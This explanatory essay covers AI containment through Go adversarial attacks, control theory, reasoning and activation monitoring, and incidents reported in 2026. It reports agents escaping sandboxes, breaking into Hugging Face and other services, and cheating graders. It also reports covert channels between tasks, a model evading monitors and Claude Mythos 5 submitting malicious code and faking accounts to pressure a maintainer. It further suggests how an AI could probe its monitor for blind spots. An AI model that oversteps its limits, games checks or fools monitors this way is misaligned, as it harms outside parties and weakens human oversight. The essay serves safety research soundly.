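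Extra time and a modest head start also helped the world's top Go player, Shin Jinseo, beat the program KataGo in July 2026. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose the terms to make the chances roughly equal. Shin started each game with two extra stones on the board, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, values at about 17 points of territory. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

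Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points, after opening with a long, well-studied sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The margin in the deciding game was 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The Chinese report also describes a psychological handicap. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a threatened group undefended, human players assume that it has already worked out the answer, so they avoid fights they might have won.

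### Winning through a blind spot

Weaker players have also beaten KataGo without any head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. While planning its moves, the adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans, yet amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

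In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

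A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of records, shows that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, which is the stronger player. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with that many extra stones would beat any normal opponent virtually every time.

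KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, which soon protected it against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
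| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first adversary in the table found an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The other three used new versions of the ring. People see little difference between these versions, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

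The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had already met. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) combines a transformer with KataGo's usual kind of network and reports that the attack's success rate fell sharply from about 70%. The full tests by Tseng and colleagues end with the May 2024 version, so a current KataGo may hold up better. But it is probably not immune, given how easily new adversaries beat each earlier repair.

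These results give people some hope of beating a system that plans better than they do. The system's developers can keep a fixed copy, run it as often as they like and search for a weakness, as Wang and colleagues did. But ordinary use may not reveal one. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. Finding them took a program that could play a huge number of games and always determine who had won. Searching for weaknesses in an AI system's plans for a business or a war would be much harder.

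An AI system that is monitored by another may use the same method against its monitor, looking for behaviour that the monitor wrongly judges to be safe. This would be easier if it could query the monitor freely and the monitor never changed. Silent alarms and frequent updates to the monitor would make it harder.

### Odds outside a game

The closest equivalent of material is whatever people control and the AI system needs, such as computers, electricity, money and physical access. titotal argues that this advantage could be enormous if people discover a hostile system early, while it still depends on servers they can shut down. People might also get help from weaker AI systems they trust, as an amateur might consult an engine. They could gain time to think by making the system wait while they check its work.

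Simplification means leaving the system fewer useful options. One participant in the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, but eventually beat the engine when it started without its bishops and knights. After a few trades, the engine had so few moves left that the participant could check each one for danger. A verified list of permitted actions similarly limits a contained system's options. If the sawmill had a much cleverer negotiator, the furniture maker could simplify too, by refusing to haggle and asking several mills for sealed bids. The negotiator would then have only a price to choose, though the furniture maker might miss a good deal.

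The comparison works less well for material, because chess pieces never change sides. An AI system can steal money, hack computers and persuade employees, and each success weakens people and strengthens the system. A chess player also controls all of their own pieces, while the resources on the human side belong to thousands of companies and governments that may not agree to use them. If they act too late, those resources may be of little use, like titotal's rook when it was stuck in the corner.

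Chess players also know that they are playing, and they can see how far ahead they are. Several of titotal's readers objected that a clever system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side. In Stratego, where the pieces are hidden, people still lose to programs that plan better. In the real world, a system might also be able to hide that it is competing with people at all.

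People in these experiments could also lose without serious consequences while they learned. titotal lost about 20 games at rook odds before getting a draw, Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and Shin needed a second game. If a single escape could be disastrous, guards may not get that practice. But the AI system may not get it either, because nobody has a simulator of such a conflict as good as the imitation players the odds engines trained against.

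Developers set a contained AI's handicap, and they may reduce it as the AI improves, like a chess player giving pieces back to an opponent who is getting better. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that if a boxed AI fails to solve the problem people want solved, they will train it to be cleverer and give it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape.

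## What control theory requires of anyone who would hold a system in check

A handicap helps guards only if they can tell what a system is doing and respond in time. Control theory sets out when that is possible. Engineers developed it for aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, and several research groups now apply it to AI.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the operators of a dam want to keep the water in the reservoir at a set level. Control engineers call the reservoir the plant, meaning the thing to be controlled. The sensor is a gauge that measures the water level. The controller is the person or program that compares the reading with the target and decides what to do, and the actuator is the floodgate, which carries out the decision. The gauge then takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Every loop has some delay, because the gauge, the controller and the gate all take time.

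In AI containment, the plant is the contained system, and the sensors are the logs and monitoring programs. The guards are the controller, and their actuators include the off switch and the permissions they can withdraw.

A dam's operators don't need to understand the weather. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that engineers never fully worked out how a jet engine behaves, but could measure a few important quantities and correct them. It proposes governing AI models in the same way. This is encouraging for guards less clever than the system they guard, but the approach works only if they measure the right quantities.

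### Kalman's two conditions

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out what a controller must be able to influence and to see. The conditions are simplest for a linear system, which changes from one step to the next according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the plant's state, u is the controller's input and y is what the sensors read. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects it, and C which parts of it reach the sensors.

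The system is controllable if the inputs can drive it from any state to any other. This is true exactly when the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

point in n independent directions. B shows what the inputs affect immediately, AB what they affect one step later, and so on. If a direction never appears in the list, no sequence of inputs can push the system that way.

In control theory, a system is observable if someone who knows its inputs can work out its state from the readings. The term describes what guards can learn about the system, not how much of its environment the system can see. A system is observable exactly when the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ include n that are linearly independent.

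Suppose a data centre's log records 100 alarms from ordinary faults on the first day, and the daily number halves each day as engineers fix the faults. Meanwhile, a program is copying itself onto machines that send nothing to the log, and the number of copies doubles daily.

| Day | Alarms per day (what the guards see) | Copies (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,024 |
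| 15 | 0.003 | 32,768 |

In this system C is (1, 0) and CA is (½, 0). Both rows have a zero in the entry for the copies, so the system fails the test. The guards could study the log forever without learning about the copies, and the readings look better as the situation gets worse. If the guards can only fix faults, the copies are also uncontrollable.

Suppose each copy sets off a thousandth of an alarm per day. C becomes (1, 0.001) and CA becomes (0.5, 0.002), which point in different directions, so the system passes. Two exact readings would reveal the single copy on day 0. But alarm counts vary by chance, and a random difference of nine alarms would look the same as 6,000 copies. The guards could not be confident until about day 13, when more than 8,000 copies would be setting off eight alarms a day. Kalman's condition is either met or not, so it doesn't show how long detection would take.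 *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies graded versions of both conditions to Mamba, a language model that carries a hidden state from word to word.

Guards don't need full observability and controllability. They only have to see and influence the parts of the system that grow, because the parts that shrink by themselves can safely stay hidden.

Researchers have begun to test whether people can steer language models at all. *GenCtrl* (2026) samples many conversations to estimate which outputs a user can obtain, and finds controllability "surprisingly fragile". In one test that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, users tried to adjust how formally a small model wrote, and could reach barely half the range after five rounds of corrections. If formality is divided into ten levels, 104 conversations are enough, by the method's formula, to find with 95% confidence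 every level that has at least a 5% chance of appearing. The sample could miss rarer outputs, which matters if the behaviour people fear is rare.

Stopping a system is a different task from adjusting its style. *Position* (2026) calls for "effective controllability", meaning how readily a deployed system yields when somebody halts, overrides or redirects it. The paper reports that current safety mechanisms often fail to provide lasting control when a system has competing objectives. A switch that cuts the power, however, does not require the system to yield.

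### Requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose somebody wants to keep a room comfortable:

| Weather | Heat the room | Do nothing | Cool the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Very cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
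| Hot | Very hot | Hot | Comfortable |

With all three responses, the room is always comfortable. Without the cooler, it will sometimes be hot, however cleverly the person uses the heater. If each response leads to a different result in each kind of weather, then

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With three kinds of weather and two responses, at least two outcomes are possible, so one of them must be wrong. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) related this limit, the law of requisite variety, to a theorem of Shannon's on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

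*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the responses a controller has from those it will actually use. A heater set never to run at full power may not give enough heat in a blizzard. Likewise, an off switch gives guards little control if so many customers depend on the system that their company would never shut it down.

Some writers on AI risk infer from Ashby's law that people cannot control a system much more capable than they are. An AI system that can write any program has far more possible moves than its guards have responses. If every move needed its own response, the guards could not counter them all.

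But a controller doesn't always need a different response for each program. Cutting the power, for example, has the same result whichever one is running. A box uses this principle by limiting how many of the system's moves can affect anything outside. If it lets out only a few yes-or-no answers, as Yampolskiy proposed, guards can prepare a response to every combination, so even a very simple controller can handle a very clever system.

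The restriction also removes useful moves. Chin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at a delivery company, where drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises but have more ways to act against the company's interests. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) makes the same point about switching from an AI to a conventional system whenever the AI crosses a safety threshold.

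### How much information control needs

Suppose guards know that some quantity lies within a range of width 1, but the range grows eightfold at every step. A 3-bit message can pick out one of eight equal parts of the new range, which brings the width back to 1. A 2-bit message can pick out only one of four, so whatever the controller does, the uncertainty doubles at every step and is over 1,000 times as large after ten.

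This is an example of the data-rate theorem. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains, the smallest capacity that can stabilise a noise-free linear system is

R = Σ log₂|λ|

bits per step, where the sum covers the growth factors λ of all the parts that grow. If a second quantity doubled at every step, the guards would need a fourth bit. With a noisy channel, each growing part needs its own reliable stream of messages, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

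These requirements are small when a process is slow. Controlling the copies that double every day takes only one bit of information a day. The log may carry millions of bits, but none of them are about the copies, so more of the same logging would not help.

Fast processes are harder to control. If the eightfold growth happened every millisecond, the guards would need 3,000 bits of information a second. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits a second. People would have to leave such a process to an automatic controller or slow it down.

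### How delay defeats a sound controller

A controller can have good sensors, enough responses and plenty of information and still fail because it acts too late. Suppose shower water is 10 degrees too hot, and at every step the person turns the tap to correct exactly the error they feel. Without delay, this fixes the temperature in one step. A long pipe delays the change, so the person is responding to an earlier tap setting.

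| Delay | Error at successive steps (degrees) |
|---|---|
| None | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One step | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10 |
| Two steps | 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40 |

The rule that works perfectly without delay makes the water temperature swing forever with a delay of one step, and swing more and more widely with a delay of two. The person can prevent this by making smaller corrections. With a two-step delay, the swings die out if each correction is less than about 62% of the error.

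A delay can make a system that grows by itself impossible to contain with the same guards and tools. Suppose the number of copies in the data centre doubled every ten minutes, starting from one, and the guards could shut down 30 every ten minutes. If they start after 50 minutes, they face 32 copies. They shut down 30, the other two become four, and they shut those down in the next round. If they start after an hour, they face 64. They shut down 30, the other 34 become 68, and the guards never catch up.

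### Safety filters

Guards who may react too late to a failure can step in before it happens. A safety filter, for example, lets an untrusted controller run a machine only while a trusted backup could still prevent an accident.

Suppose an AI system is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The filter checks once a second. When the wall is 70 metres away, the filter can let the AI hold its speed, because the car will still have 50 metres at the next check. At 50 metres the filter must apply the brakes, because another second at that speed would leave only 30.

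To do this for any machine, engineers give each state s a safety margin h(s), which is negative if an accident has happened. They then calculate

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows if the controller takes action a. V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the backup does as well as possible from now on. If it is negative, an accident is inevitable under any policy, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explains. The filter therefore blocks any action that leads to a state with a negative V. Some filters then hand over to the backup, as in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025), while the one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) changes the proposed action as little as possible.

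The filter works however clever or hostile the driver is, as long as the brakes work and the calculation is right. Like a verified container, it makes no assumptions about the AI's goals. The furniture maker could apply the same idea by letting its agent place only orders that can be cancelled within a day, and checking them every evening. But the company can't undo a leak once a rival has read a confidential contract, so there the filter would have to block the message before the agent sent it.

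Nobody can calculate V exactly for complicated machines, so researchers train neural networks to estimate it. The guarantee then becomes statistical, and an estimate that is right in nearly every ordinary situation may still fail against an opponent that looks for the situations where it is wrong.

### When the plant is an opponent

Kalman's conditions describe a plant, such as a reservoir, that follows fixed rules whatever the controller intends. An AI system working against its guards could choose the moves they handle worst, or behave differently when it thought they were watching. Planning against such a system requires game theory. *Out of Control* (2025), which argues that alignment needs formal control theory, includes game-theoretic methods for adversarial settings in its list of tools.

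In a safety filter, the formula hardly changes:

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a, d)) }

The new term d is the opponent's move, and the filter now assumes the worst one. If an opponent could halve the car's grip by pouring oil on the road, the car would need 80 metres to stop, and the filter would have to intervene much earlier. Engineers already build such filters, and *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does so with adversarial reinforcement learning. But somebody has to list the moves the opponent could make. That is feasible for a car or a narrow software interface, but in what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, the list may omit the move the opponent uses.

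There are other doubts about how much of the theory carries over. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* notes that control methods are hard to transfer to AI in general because they rely on explicit mathematical descriptions. Chin and colleagues object that governments and teachers can be in control without the physical levers that engineering definitions assume. Their broader definition of control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* treats deterministic systems as a much easier case than systems that behave partly at random.

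Amo Alonso and Pavone are far more optimistic, but they admit that the classical tools were not made for systems with billions of parameters. They also point out that someone supervising an AI agent from outside sees only its outputs and can influence it only through what it reads. They think this kind of oversight should be the "last line of defense", behind controllers that act inside the model. In one experiment they describe, a controller used a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to measure how negative its text was becoming. It then adjusted those activations just enough to keep the tone within set limits. Controlling a plan or an intention this way would first require a way to measure it.

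### How much of an AI's internal state people can read

A standard language model works out each word from the preceding text and has no other memory. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, proved that such a model's state is therefore observable to anyone who can see all the text. But if the provider adds instructions the user can't see, different internal states can produce the same visible words.

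A developer can see those instructions and record every activation, so in Kalman's sense nothing is hidden. But nobody knows which combination of billions of numbers amounts to a plan to deceive, so guards need a way to translate the numbers into words.

The easiest translation to get is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called a chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring it:

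1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
4. A monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it.
5. The monitor does better with the text than it would by watching only the model's actions.

These conditions have become harder to meet in 2026. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

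OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitors miss more, just as a quiet log could mean fewer faults or more hidden copies. Astra also did better than Sol on separate tests of whether it respects security limits, so its behaviour probably did improve, but the flags alone can't show this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later cautions that not observing failures does not establish reliability.

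*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. But training can also make it harder. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise bad intentions in the written reasoning, the model may learn to hide them while behaving as before. Developers could then no longer rely on the reasoning as a sensor.

Other tools read the activations directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a pair of networks, one that describes an activation in English and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to a commentary, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions showed Claude registering that it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude's written answers did not reveal this.

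Such descriptions can also be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate. If the first network swapped "buy" and "sell" in every description and the second swapped them back, the reconstruction would not suffer, but people reading the descriptions would learn the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this in general and then tested how useful the descriptions are. A language model acting as monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from among very similar false ones. It closed 92% to 100% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score when it could read the conversation, but with only the descriptions it closed 12% for one model and about 25% for another.

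In another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the question sometimes caused a model's answer. A simple statistical test on the activations could detect this, but the descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint. These were small models, and descriptions of larger ones may be better. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that a related kind of tool can develop blind spots for the concepts its trainers wanted it to detect.

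For now, guards can learn more from these tools than from a model's answers alone, but finding no problem with them is weak evidence that none exists. Guards can also measure some dangers without examining the model. For example, an electricity meter on the data centre's other machines could have revealed the hidden copies, whatever the program wrote in its reasoning.

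## How real containment of AI systems performed in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers and a government institute reported that AI systems had acted outside the limits set for them. Some reports include dates, and one includes times to the minute, so we can examine separately whether the barrier held, how soon anyone noticed, and how long it took to stop the system.

### The breach of Hugging Face

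In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a program. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

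According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service inside the research environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

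Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a day later they connected this activity to Hugging Face. They stopped the tests, removed accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected machines. By 23 July they thought they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they found another version still running on 29 July.

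The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were looking for solutions to the test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93% came from this group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the days of attacks on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

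This mistake is a problem for designs, such as the sealed room of Cohen and colleagues, that try to ensure an agent gains nothing by influencing the outside world. The agents in July also had nothing to gain outside, but they didn't know that, and their uncertainty about the grading program made them more dangerous.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The people responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was.

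On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue. A week later, the agents used a shared service so heavily that it stopped working. Responders found that the agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

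People already had some of the information they needed, so better detection would not have been enough. OpenAI also had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so an unfamiliar kind of escape might be harder to catch. The responders would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do in June.

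### The August pause

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of much more dangerous cyberattacks.

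In the new monitoring, detectors read a model's activations as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the staff. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

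OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. This is well within what Babcock and colleagues thought responsible developers might accept. The delays to research may have been a bigger burden than the added computing.

Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

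### The escape on 20 September

The next escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences, during an ordinary training exercise unrelated to hacking. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a research model had to identify a person from clues in blogs. When its search got stuck, it found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot.

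An alert went off after about 12 minutes, and a person began reviewing it about 3 minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Staff stopped the model manually after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

| | July breach | September escape |
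|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Identifying a person from clues in blogs |
| Limit crossed | No internet access, no access to other companies' systems | No internet access |
| Known effect outside | Intrusion into Hugging Face and other services | Contact with a chatbot |
| Time from internet access to the alert that led to a shutdown | 11 days | About 12 minutes |
| How it ended | Staff stopped the tests, then the whole family of models | Staff stopped the model after about two and a half hours |

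OpenAI detected the second escape more than a thousand times as fast as the first, but its response improved less. People had the right information within 15 minutes, yet needed more than two hours to carry out what should have been the simplest step. In control theory, this is an actuator delay, which can be as harmful as a sensor delay. A system that could do in two hours what took the July agents 13 hours would have had administrator-level access before anyone stopped it.

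### A training environment without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have access to the live internet during training. They still need to practise searching and browsing, so OpenAI stored a large collection of web pages for them to use offline. This contains the models more tightly than a filtered connection would, but it makes their training somewhat less realistic.

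OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that are supposed to keep programs apart), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Some exits therefore remained even after a major effort to close them. The communication between tasks used covert channels, which Lampson had warned about 53 years earlier. 机器之心 points out that most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the communication tests, the researchers had also told the agents which direction to send messages in or how to encode them, so the experiments do not show that AI systems would start talking to each other in secret.

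It is better for OpenAI's own models to find these routes during a test than for another model to find them during training. But each round of testing reveals only the flaws that current models can find. A more capable model may find others, just as new adversaries kept finding ways to beat repaired versions of KataGo.

### The 35-second halt

In November, OpenAI addressed the shutdown problem with a central system called Control Room. Before a research job gets more output from a model, the system checks that the job still has permission to run. If somebody has ordered a halt, the model produces nothing more for that job. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the halt. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the remaining delay comes from stored permissions and that OpenAI hopes to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or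 somebody tampers with it, models stop by default.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which was at least 15 minutes in September. If the reviewer had ordered a halt immediately, Control Room would have stopped the model about 16 minutes after it escaped. That would be much faster than two and a half hours, but a system can steal a password in far less time.

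OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, puts these measures into a plan with three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The system automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky an activity is. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

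A halt also works only on models that run on the developer's computers. The models in both OpenAI cases ran there, so staff could always stop them once they decided to, even while the models' actions affected other companies. Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. On 19 July, a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes.

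### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, runs cybersecurity tests in which models try to break into a practice network. During one of these tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

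Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so it did not have to break out of anything to reach the project. It did go beyond the intended scope of the test. The incident therefore shows how the model behaved when it was free to act, but it is weak evidence about whether containment would have held it. It was not the only case, since the institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 test runs (程, 2026, *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*).

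*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked because it thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the same model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers to questions about ethics may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

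Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or just better at recognising tests. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Systems that were not trying to escape

These systems were trying to finish a task and the limits were in the way, as Babcock and colleagues had predicted in 2016 with their Super Mario Brothers example. None of the systems is known to have wanted freedom, so containment matters even if AI systems never have lasting goals of their own.

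The evidence about barriers probably also applies to a system that wants to escape. If an agent can get through a barrier while looking for an answer to a test, an equally capable agent that is determined to leave should be able to as well. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to have no route to the internet, but the agents found one through a service that was there for another purpose. The assumption of effect exclusivity was therefore false, regardless of what the agents intended.

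The evidence about detection carries over much less well. The July agents overloaded a service, left messages where other agents could read them, and wrote down their plans in plain English. Some did try to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. In an earlier case that OpenAI describes, a model that the company's staff were using got around a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. A system trying to escape would have good reason to keep quiet, avoid causing an outage and wait for a better opportunity. The 12 minutes it took to raise an alert in September is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice such a system.

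The agents in these cases were also not trying to prevent a shutdown, so nobody knows how well the 35-second halt would work against a system that was. Models stop when Control Room fails, which should help, because a system that disabled the switch would also stop itself.

The July agents were also a weaker opponent than a single planner with the same skills might be. They interfered with each other's work, and some refused to take part. One stopped because it thought an attack would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A system with one consistent aim might have wasted less effort, or it might have kept to its first judgment and not attacked.

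### Ordinary lapses or a warning

A sceptic could read all of this as ordinary security mistakes. OpenAI gave models a hacking test with tasks that may have been impossible, turned off safeguards, left its monitors off and ignored an alarm. Companies make similar mistakes when no AI is involved. When OpenAI repeated the July test with the instructions and supporting software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold. A sceptic might also suspect that developers like to advertise how powerful their models are. In a headline about Anthropic's report that Claude had hacked three companies, the analyst firm Constellation Research asked, "Real worry or marketing?"

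Marketing does not explain why Hugging Face reported a break-in before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. The argument that ordinary mistakes were to blame is much stronger, and better security would have prevented much of the harm. But people will keep making mistakes, so containment has to work despite them. The September escape also happened during a harmless exercise, at a company that was paying close attention. A gap that would matter little with ordinary software can matter a great deal when thousands of capable agents are looking for a way around whatever blocks them.

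Others see the incidents as evidence that people are close to losing control of AI. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Common Dreams, called the July breach "a quintessential warning shot". OpenAI used the same term, and said the breach showed that agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

The breach supports that limited claim, but it was far from an irreversible loss of control. Staff regained control in every case described here, and the harm was small compared with what human criminals do. Someone who holds the alarmed view can fairly reply that these systems were not competing with the people who regained control, and that the next systems will be more capable. The incidents make it hard to argue that current boxes are secure, but they don't show whether people could still stop a system after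 it got out.

### What nobody reports

Developers choose most of what the public learns about these incidents. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) shows that the account of the July breach grew over several weeks because OpenAI found more organisations that the agents had affected. According to 程, Anthropic discovered its three cases only when it reviewed its records after hearing about OpenAI's. Other developers may have similar cases that they have not looked for or have decided not to publish. OpenAI has published more than most, so the number of reports does not show that its containment is the worst.

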